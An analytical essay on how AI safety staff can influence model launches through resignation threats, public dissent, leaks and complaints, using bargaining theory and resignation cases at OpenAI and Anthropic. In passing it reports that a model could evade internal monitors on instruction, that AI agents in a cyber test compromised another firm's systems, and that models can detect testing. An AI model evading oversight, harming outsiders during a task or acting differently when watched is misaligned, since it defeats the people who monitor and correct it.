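# Resignation threats, public dissent and leaks as leverage over AI launch decisions

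## Who decides on a launch, and what safety staff can do without a veto

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Such a remark has no formal power over a launch. At OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people who test a new model for dangers give their findings to someone else, who decides whether to launch it.

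A launch decision is the company's choice to release a model or feature, delay it, release it with limits, or cancel it. Safety staff are the researchers and engineers who measure dangerous abilities, build safeguards and study how models misbehave. They mostly advise on launch decisions, without a veto. A veto would give them a formal right to stop a launch, and others in the company could not simply override them. They may have informal leverage, which is influence based on what they could do to the company rather than on a formal right to decide. How much they need this leverage depends on how much weight the formal procedure already gives their advice.

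### From trained model to release

All three companies publish roughly the same procedure for the most severe risks. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and write up the results along with the planned safeguards. Reviewers judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and someone with authority approves the release or holds it. The procedures cover catastrophes such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research faster than anyone can manage. Many staff objections concern smaller harms. OpenAI, for instance, removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handles it through usage rules and other policies, so the procedure doesn't cover a researcher's worry about users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

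The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached "High" capability, where it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, or "Critical" capability, where it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Testers compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that makes recommendations to leadership. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials.

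If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, requests more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions. It commits to keeping its proposals as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

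Everything up to this point is advice. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Above the chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them, which the safety staff cannot do. The advisory group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is ambiguous.

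This is in some tension with the rules in the same document. A system with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, states that the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but leadership makes the final decision on whether that risk is acceptable. The rule probably still helps an objector a little, because an executive who overrides the advisory group does so against a documented recommendation, and any employee may ask for a summary of it, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

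In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

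Anthropic comes closer to giving a safety official a veto. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), in-house experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member designated to run the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. It is unclear whether this amounts to a veto, because the policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for disagreements between the two or for removing the officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

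Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so the draft that experts are arguing over may not cover the model that is about to ship. Anthropic does commit to a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was committed until February 2026 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It now commits to delay only in particular competitive situations, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. In other situations it may still pause but does not promise to. An employee who objects to a launch is therefore less able to point to a broken promise and will more often have to dispute the company's judgment.

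Google DeepMind has published some detail about how it tests models before launch, but not about how it decides to launch them. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), staff assess a new frontier model before its first outside release. They run "early warning evaluations" to see how near the model is to a critical capability level, the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. If the model has reached such a level, they write an assessment of the remaining risk and a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Release comes only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

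The framework has no name for that function. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and that an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements it. The framework, whose governance section is a single paragraph, does not make clear whether a safety objection alone could block a release at the forum. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls that section thin and notes how much the company relies on its own judgment.

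One further feature of all three procedures weakens an objector's hand. Executives can argue that a launch adds little danger because other companies' models are already as dangerous:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparable system without them, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it says so publicly, and that its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.
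- Google DeepMind may count the abilities and safeguards of publicly available models when it judges the added risk of misuse.
- Anthropic allows the argument too, but where it plays a major role the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report explicitly.

A tester who has shown that a model is dangerous may thus have won only half the argument.

### Exit, voice and the five actions open to staff

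The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by objecting internally or in public, which he called voice. Staff at AI companies can combine the two, and they can also leak information or make a whistleblower complaint. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information, usually to a reporter. A whistleblower complaint is a report of suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority or a designated internal channel. It is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it.

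Five actions follow from these definitions.

| Action | Who hears it first | Can it come before the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Private threat to leave | Managers, executives, perhaps a director | Yes, and it can affect that launch only if it does |
| Public resignation | Colleagues, reporters, customers, lawmakers | Yes, if the person knows the plan and goes in time |
| Criticism while employed | Colleagues, or the public through a post or open letter | Yes, at any stage |
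| Leak | A reporter, then the public and the executives together | Yes, if the reporter can confirm and publish quickly |
| Complaint to an authority | Officials; the company may not know for some time | Yes, but officials need time, and may lack the power to stop a release |

Leike made his remark as part of a public resignation. It reached a large audience, but a person who resigns can no longer take part in the next review. A private threat to resign instead reaches the few people who can change the decision, and if it succeeds, outsiders may never learn of it. The threat also has to be credible, because a manager who doubts that the person would have reason to carry it out if ignored can wait.

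All of these actions depend on staff knowing about a problem before the release, and company procedures help somewhat with that. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions with all regular-clearance staff. At OpenAI, employees have to ask, and they receive a summary. Wide circulation lets more people make informed objections, but it also increases the number of people who could leak, which gives a company some reason to limit access.

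Staff can also use internal complaint channels. At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company carries it out. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of non-compliance, offers more than one recipient, promises protection from retaliation and updates the board every quarter. If an investigation substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, the company is to notify the board promptly. However, a launch can easily happen before an investigation ends. The larger problem is that Anthropic's channel is for breaches of the policy. If executives read the experts' warning and release the model anyway, they may have judged badly, but they followed the procedure, so an expert who objects to the decision has little to report.

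A newer option for staff is to raise concerns with outside assessors whom the company has invited in. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its models and safeguards independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for discussions with employees. Under such a protocol, an employee can take a concern to someone who does not report to the chief executive without leaking.

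### What counts as an effect

People who ask whether dissent "worked" often mean different things. Seven outcomes need telling apart:

- **Cancellation:** the company gives up the model or feature.
- **Delay:** it releases later than it had planned.
- **Added limits:** it releases to fewer users, with some abilities switched off, or with stronger safeguards.
- **More testing or disclosure:** it runs evaluations, or publishes findings, that it would otherwise have skipped.
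- **A change of company policy:** it alters the rules for later launches, or for how it treats staff, while the disputed launch goes ahead.
- **Public attention only:** the press and politicians take notice and the company does nothing different.
- **No change:** neither the company nor the public reacts.

Delay, added limits and disclosure can occur together, as they did with OpenAI's model Astra in 2026. In early August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and would slow Astra's development and step up testing, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), described several weeks of delay to parts of development and release, and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It initially limited advanced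 cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The general release followed two days later, with a summary of the risks. In that summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

The delay is hard to measure even in this well-documented case. Axios noted that the timing of the release was already unclear, so an outsider cannot say how many days the delay lasted. The causes also overlap, since OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks in response to a separate incident, in which AI agents running a cyber test had compromised another company's systems.

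OpenAI attributes the delay to test results and the framework. If that is right, safety staff influenced the launch through formal advice without having to threaten anything, and the case is not evidence of informal leverage. But the account could be true and still omit part of the cause. Managers sometimes change a plan because they expect staff to object, so no objection ever appears, an effect known as anticipated reaction. The public announcement could be the same whether an executive added two weeks of testing because the results looked bad or because senior researchers would otherwise have quit.

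## When a threat should change a launch decision: the theory

Researchers who might quit can influence a launch plan without quitting. Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, because a manager who ignores it may lose that person. But the option to leave can drain an organisation of its critics. Those who care most about quality tend to go first, and they are usually the people who would have argued hardest had they stayed. In Hirschman's example of a declining public school, once the keenest parents have moved their children to private schools, officials hear fewer complaints and have less reason to improve the school.

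On this argument, a safety researcher has the most influence while still employed and free to leave. AI researchers are freer to leave than most employees. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the successes of staff campaigns up to 2019 to a shared culture and a shortage of talent. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that researchers should "vote with their feet", since they "individually have a lot of power".

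Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a side is stronger the more a breakdown in talks would hurt its opponent and the less it would hurt itself. A threat to resign over a launch therefore works only if resignations would hurt the company more than giving way would, and if the staff are willing to accept what they would lose by leaving.

### What the company weighs

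A company that looks only at its own costs should give way if

*p* × *L* > *D* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that staff carry out the threat if the company ignores it, and *L* is the loss to the company if they do. *D* is the loss from delaying the launch, and *R* is the loss from inviting further threats by giving in to this one.

*p* should include only departures that a concession would prevent. If a researcher has already accepted another job, the company gains nothing by delaying the launch. *L* includes more than the cost of recruitment, because work stops, colleagues may follow and customers may become alarmed. Belfield points out that technology products need constant upkeep, which makes it hard for managers to wait out a dispute with staff, and that companies selling to the public are more exposed to public opinion. Safety staff have less leverage, though, because the company can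 often ship without them, at least for a while. Its loss may consist mostly of damaged reputation, legal risk and the engineers who leave with them.

*D* is a net cost. By waiting, the company loses revenue and perhaps a lead over rivals, but it may also avoid an accident. If researchers convince executives that the model is likely to cause an expensive disaster, *D* can fall below zero, and the company will delay without any threat. This is ordinary persuasion, but in practice it is hard to separate from leverage, because a researcher's willingness to give up a well-paid job over a warning gives executives some reason to believe it.

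The economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning behind *R* in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A negotiator can refuse a concession by pointing to everyone else who would then demand the same. This works best for someone with many other negotiations to protect, as an AI company has, because it has a launch every few months and many teams with something to object to.

### Whether the staff would really go

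A worker will carry out a threat to resign only if they expect the good of leaving to outweigh the pay, shares and inside influence they would give up. By the time they must decide, the company has already refused their demand, and one resignation will probably not stop the launch. Leaving may still bring outside pressure, affect a later launch or satisfy the worker's conscience, but an executive may doubt that these reasons are enough to make the worker leave.

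Schelling treats this as the central problem of threats. A strike over a few cents an hour hurts both sides, so once the threat has failed, the union has no reason to carry it out. The threat works only if the union can arrange beforehand to have such a reason. Schelling illustrates this kind of arrangement with a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. The seller can see that the buyer will not go higher, and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

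Researchers can make a threat to resign more credible by getting a job offer before they speak to the executive, or by telling colleagues in advance which decision would make them leave, so that staying would embarrass them. Schelling adds that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle than when they name a point on a scale. A researcher who promises to leave if the company ships a model without the safeguards its own framework requires is easier to believe than one who demands five more weeks of testing. Published commitments are therefore useful to objectors, and Anthropic removed one in February 2026 when it dropped its general promise to pause.

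A wholly private threat is less believable than a public one, because the person making it stakes their reputation only if others will find out whether they kept their word. But an executive who gives way to a public threat shows every other team that threats work. Going public therefore raises both *p* and *R*, and I see no general reason why either should rise more.

The company can also protect itself. Schelling thought the target's best defence was to act before anyone makes the threat. An executive who promises customers a release date partly does this, because having to break the promise makes a delay worse for the company. A manager can also change what is being bargained over, for example by offering the objectors a larger research budget instead of a delay. Because this lets them back down without appearing to, the manager has less reason to fear their threat.

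### An invented example

To use invented figures, suppose that delaying a model's release would cost a company $400 million, and executives estimate that giving way to a threat would cost another $100 million by encouraging more threats. They should give way only if ignoring the threat would cost more than $500 million.

One replaceable researcher threatens to leave. Executives think the researcher is 50% likely to go (*p* = 0.5) and expect to lose $20 million if that happens. The expected loss is $10 million, a fiftieth of what it would need to be to change the launch decision. Even if executives were certain the researcher would leave, it would be only $20 million.

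Then thirty key staff make the same threat. Executives think they are slightly less likely to follow through (*p* = 0.4), but losing all thirty would cost $1.5 billion. The expected loss is $600 million, so the company should delay. The assumed loss per person is $50 million rather than $20 million because these people are harder to replace and nobody would be left to cover for them.

The table changes one thing at a time in the case of the thirty.

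| What changes | Value of the threat (*p* × *L*) | Cost of giving way (*D* + *R*) | Should the company give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600m | $500m | Yes |
| Staff are easier to replace (*L* = $1bn) | $400m | $500m | No |
| Executives doubt the threat (*p* = 0.3) | $450m | $500m | No |
| Each person decides alone | about $252m | $500m | No |
| The threat comes early (*D* = $150m) | $600m | $250m | Yes |
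| The threat comes on the eve of launch (*D* = $700m) | $600m | $800m | No |
| Rivals are ready to hire (*p* = 0.6) | $900m | $500m | Yes |
| Other teams are watching (*R* = $250m) | $600m | $650m | No |

In the basic case, there is a 40% chance that all thirty people leave together. In the row on deciding alone, each person has a separate 40% chance of leaving, so about twelve leave on average. If the loss grows with the square of the number who leave, so that losing half the group costs the company a quarter as much as losing everyone, the expected loss is less than half that in the basic case, even though each person is just as likely to leave.

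How easily the company can replace the people threatening to resign matters nearly as much. The threat fails once the loss from their leaving drops below $1.25 billion, so the company could weaken it by training deputies or spreading knowledge across more teams. AI systems will have the same effect if they take over more of the research.

A delay costs a company least before it has booked advertising and promised the model to customers, but the tests that would justify an objection often finish late. Staff who wait for good evidence may therefore end up asking for a more expensive delay.

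Rivals that are ready to hire make it easier for staff to leave, which raises *p*. They probably also raise *L*, because the people who leave will strengthen a competitor. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, Microsoft had offered them jobs.

A race between companies has a less certain effect. It makes delay more expensive, and it lets executives argue that the danger will arrive anyway, which may weaken an objector's reasons for leaving. If a race raises *D* from $400 million to $700 million, the thirty staff must be worth more than $2 billion to the company for their threat to succeed. They could be, since talent is also worth more in a race. But a race can also change what staff are willing to fight over. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence, from outside the academic literature, that workers at big AI companies have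 resisted military work less in recent years, amid talk of a race with China. This evidence is far from showing that the talk caused the decline in resistance.

### Getting thirty people to move together

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how much can depend on one member of a group. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.

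Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people with a threshold of *x* or lower. If a share *r* has joined so far, the share in the next round is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is dangerous, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, junior researchers and people whose visas depend on their jobs probably have higher thresholds too.

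If the thirty staff in the example have thresholds from 0 to 29, all of them will leave. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead needs two colleagues to leave first, only one person leaves. An outsider would see a revolt in the first case and one unhappy employee in the second, although opinion in the two groups is almost identical. Granovetter warns against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome in this way. Executives may therefore be able to keep twenty-nine people by satisfying one. Staff can defend themselves with a conditional pledge, in which each agrees to leave only if, say, twenty others sign, so that nobody has to be the second to leave.

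Good outside jobs can make such organising less likely, as the political scientist Scott Gehlbach (2006) found in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. In his model, the leaders and members of an organisation disagree over a policy *x*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Members receive a payoff of *x* and leaders receive 1 − *x*. For a launch, 0 could stand for an unrestricted release on schedule and 1 for everything the safety staff want.

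If the staff leave, they receive *s* and the company receives *c*. These add up to less than 1, so the two sides together do better if the staff stay. The game then runs as follows:

1. Staff decide whether to pay a cost *w* to organise.
2. If they do not, the company makes a single offer, just good enough to keep them: *x* = *s*.
3. If they do, the two sides bargain and split equally what they save by avoiding a departure, which gives *x* = (1 + *s* − *c*)/2.

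Organising pays when *w* is less than the difference between those two results, (1 − *s* − *c*)/2. If *s* = 0.2, *c* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.15, disorganised staff get a policy of 0.2 and organised staff get 0.4. The gain of 0.2 exceeds *w*, so they organise. If rivals then offer better jobs and *s* rises to 0.4, disorganised staff get 0.4 and organised staff would get 0.5. The gain of 0.1 is less than *w*, so staff no longer organise, but the release is exactly as cautious as before.

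The company's loss from a departure, which sets *c*, does not affect what disorganised staff receive, because the company gives them just enough to make them stay. A large *L* in the earlier inequality therefore helps staff only if they have organised to make a demand.

Gehlbach also considers leaders who can change the rules. They always gain by making it harder to organise, but making it harder to leave is riskier because people who cannot leave are more likely to organise. East Germany's government suppressed protest while encouraging some of its loudest opponents to emigrate. A company could similarly discourage internal petitions while offering a persistent critic generous terms to leave.

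Loyalty can help or hurt staff in the same model. Executives can concede less if attachment to the company's mission makes leaving painful, but staff may gain if it makes them more willing to take on the trouble of organising. Many safety researchers joined because they thought the work was important, and it is hard to predict which effect will dominate.

The model assumes that all members are alike and that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Gehlbach lists both assumptions among its limits, and Leonard Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* objects that such formal models neglect how limited chances to leave can provoke collective action. Schoppa expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but to be less responsive in between. AI safety staff may well be in between, because the boldest can find other work and go, while those who remain have shares and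 projects they would rather not lose.

### Why leverage is hard to see

In Gehlbach's model, nobody leaves when there is full information. The company concedes whatever it must to keep people, so the threat of leaving influences its decision without anyone resigning. Schelling used a different argument to reach a similar result, that the more certain it is that someone will carry out a threat, the less likely they are to have to.

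A visible resignation therefore often means that a threat failed. The executives may have misjudged the person's resolve, or they may have understood it and decided that the launch was worth more. In the invented example, they should let the single researcher go even if they are certain the researcher will leave. Some resignations involve no threat, since people who find a company reckless may leave because the work has become unpleasant or would go better elsewhere. Counting public resignations that were followed by unchanged launches would be a poor way to measure what staff can achieve.

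Resigning also works only once. A union that carries out a strike threat makes its next threat more believable, and Schelling regarded this long-run gain as a major reason to follow through. A researcher who resigns won't negotiate with that company again. Any gain in credibility goes to the colleagues who stay, and they may be worse placed to use it. In the earlier example of thirty people with thresholds from 0 to 29, if the person with threshold 0 has already quit over a previous launch, the other twenty-nine will wait for each other indefinitely, unless they count that departure as the first move. Hirschman worried about losing the readiest critics, and losing just one can be enough to cause this problem.

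The political theorist Carl Friedrich's *Man and His Government* (1963) has a chapter on influence and what he called the rule of anticipated reactions. If managers change a plan because they expect safety staff to object, even the staff may not know that they influenced it. An outsider who sees no objections therefore can't easily tell whether managers are avoiding a conflict with powerful staff or the staff have too little power to bother objecting.

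The idea of anticipated reaction is easy to abuse, because someone determined to find hidden influence could read it into any silence, but it does have consequences that an observer could check. Gehlbach advises looking at the policy leaders choose, since we can learn little from counts of departures and complaints alone. If a company became more cautious just after a rival began recruiting its safety staff, and its own test results had not changed, anticipated reaction would be a plausible explanation. Planning documents that mention likely resignations would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

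### Whether to stay or leave

The main argument for staying is that if a worried researcher leaves, the company will probably hire someone less worried. Even ten worried researchers in an otherwise careless company could gather evidence of danger, monitor how colleagues use models internally, and do research that other companies could adopt. They would have little political capital, so they would have to choose measures that demand almost nothing of everyone else. The main objection is that hardly any useful safeguard demands so little, since even asking another team for information takes up its time. The company might also come to see safety-minded recruits as a nuisance and stop hiring them.

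Employees who leave also give up access to information. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* estimates that working as a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. The loss is smaller for people with friends inside, who hear a fair amount that is neither public nor an important commercial secret. But they are least likely to hear commercially sensitive information, which often includes launch plans.

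People who favour leaving AI companies doubt that the influence they have inside justifies staying. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to job descriptions that present AI companies as safety organisations, because they make the companies look more careful than they have been. A respected safety team could have the same effect. *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a discussion on the same forum, includes the argument that people who hoped for influence "in the room" would have more if they spoke out and added to outside pressure and regulation. One respondent accepts that working with AI companies could keep people quiet, but thinks the same problem arises with any powerful institution and is worse among people who want jobs in AI policy. On that view, the argument shows only that some people should keep their distance.

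Hirschman had noticed a related danger among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their colleagues cast them as official dissenters, which eased the doubters' consciences but made their objections predictable and therefore easy to discount. A safety researcher who raises concerns at every launch review and never leaves could end up in the same position.

For a particular launch, I think the theory favours someone who is still inside and ready to go over someone who has already gone.

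Former staff usually learn of a release too late to affect it, and the company has already dealt with the effects of losing them. Leaving makes more sense for someone who has given up on influencing launches from within and hopes to change laws or public opinion instead.

But the best reason for staying, that leaving would hand the job to someone careless, also weakens the threat to leave. An executive who hears a researcher give that reason can reasonably set *p* close to zero. To keep the threat credible, the researcher has to choose in advance a decision that would make them leave, tell the executive what it is, and intend to follow through even though the work would suffer.

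## Individual resignations and what followed them

People who have already resigned can no longer threaten to do so. The public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 therefore test only whether leaving and giving a reason changes what a company does next.

The history of a resignation can show why the person says they left, the order of events and how the company responded, but not what the company would have done if the person had stayed. It also leaves out threats that managers settled privately. Three months is a reasonable period to look for effects, because these companies launch something every few months and too many other causes intervene over a longer period.

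### Leike and Sutskever, May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led its Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024, and made no complaint. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and that it would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike explained his resignation three days later. Besides his remark about shiny products, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He did not name any launch that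 OpenAI should have stopped or any rule it had broken.

The nearest launch was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had presented the day before Sutskever's announcement. Neither man asked the company to withdraw it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team into its other research groups. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised. In August Altman repeated the 20% figure, but for safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is easier to keep because the company decides what counts as a safety effort.

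The most likely effect of the resignations was on governance. On May 28 OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member, and the company announced that it had begun training its next major model. But that month reporters had also revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk the shares of departing staff, such as the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised the company, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices resembled hers. The resignations or either of these controversies could have persuaded the board that it needed to look more careful.

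Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Losing a senior researcher to a direct rival did not lead OpenAI to change a launch.

### Brundage, October 2024

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness and studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. When he resigned on October 23, 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and added that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and did not accuse the company of any particular failure.

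Brundage did not object to any upcoming release. OpenAI launched the full version of its reasoning model o1 about six weeks after he resigned, and its video generator Sora a few days later.

The company said it supported Brundage's decision to leave. Brundage said it also offered him funding, model credits and early model access for his new work. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team and divided the work among other groups. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left about a month later and cited his departure and the end of the team among her reasons.

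In both 2024 cases, a team that raised awkward questions ceased to exist when its leader left. The resignations may not have been the only cause. Leike's team was already short of computing power, and a leader may leave because a team is losing support. But the result is close to what Hirschman feared, since the colleagues who stayed had lost both a senior critic and a group whose job was to raise such questions.

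### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In a letter he published on February 9, 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example that an outsider could check. He planned to turn to writing and poetry.

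Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 four days earlier, and Sharma did not criticise that release. The company told CNN it was grateful for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Sharma's letter did not prevent that decision. He may have known the change was coming and left partly because of it, but he did not mention it in the letter, and the order of events is not enough to tell.

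Zoë Hitzig, an economist, had worked at OpenAI for two years on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on the same day as Sharma and explained why in The New York Times. Hers is the only one of these resignations aimed at a particular launch, the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT.

Users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and Hitzig feared that a company dependent on advertisers would gradually find reasons to exploit that information. She did not claim that advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first version of the ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but she worried about later versions. She also proposed alternatives, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access for everyone else.

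OpenAI had already responded to such concerns in January, promising that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's replies and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig resigned on the day the advertising test began, and the test went ahead. The timing was good for attracting attention but left little room to bargain, because OpenAI had already announced the plan and signed up advertisers.

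### Coxon's warning, September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in a thread of seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. His work was on making models more capable, and he was not on the safety staff. He could describe what people inside the companies believed, but he had no special expertise in how Anthropic reviews a launch.

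Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, spending the last few months at Anthropic. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted their fear in private but used milder words with the press.

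Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

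Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he worried that in future a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He was also worried that models can now detect when people are testing them. He named no model that Anthropic should have held back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra five days before the thread, but Coxon's complaint was about the race as a whole.

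The warning was too broad for Anthropic to satisfy Coxon with a specific concession, such as adding a test or postponing a release. He was also leaving the industry, so his departure would not strengthen a rival. The threat to resign would have been weak if judged by how his absence would affect the company's work.

The Associated Press reported that the resignation posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, in a story carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

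Paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who publicly confirmed what Coxon had written. They surely helped, but the first of them replied when the count was already climbing steeply, so the numbers don't show how much they added to the effect of the original posts. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, which it published 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

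Forlini (2026) objected in Fortune that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. The criticism is only partly fair, because Coxon had suggested in the thread that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

A week after resigning, he set out his disagreement with Anthropic's leaders in a public question-and-answer session, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) covered in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). He rejected their reasoning that a race was inevitable and that Anthropic should therefore be in it. He thought this belief had helped start the latest race, towards AI that builds its own successors. He also thought they distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much to believe that negotiation could work.

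### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

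The 10% figure is one person's estimate. His statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because his job is to know the state of alignment research. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for extreme caution, and two of its safety employees wrote that they too thought the companies should slow down.

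The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private opinion once they see that others share it. It resembles Granovetter's crowd, in which one person goes first and others follow. But here the others spoke up and kept their jobs. Agreeing with a colleague who has left takes far less sacrifice than leaving, so a cascade of agreement doesn't necessarily make a mass resignation more likely.

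Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded within the week. On September 13 he told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also defended staying in the race, saying that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology, which would itself make a disaster more likely.

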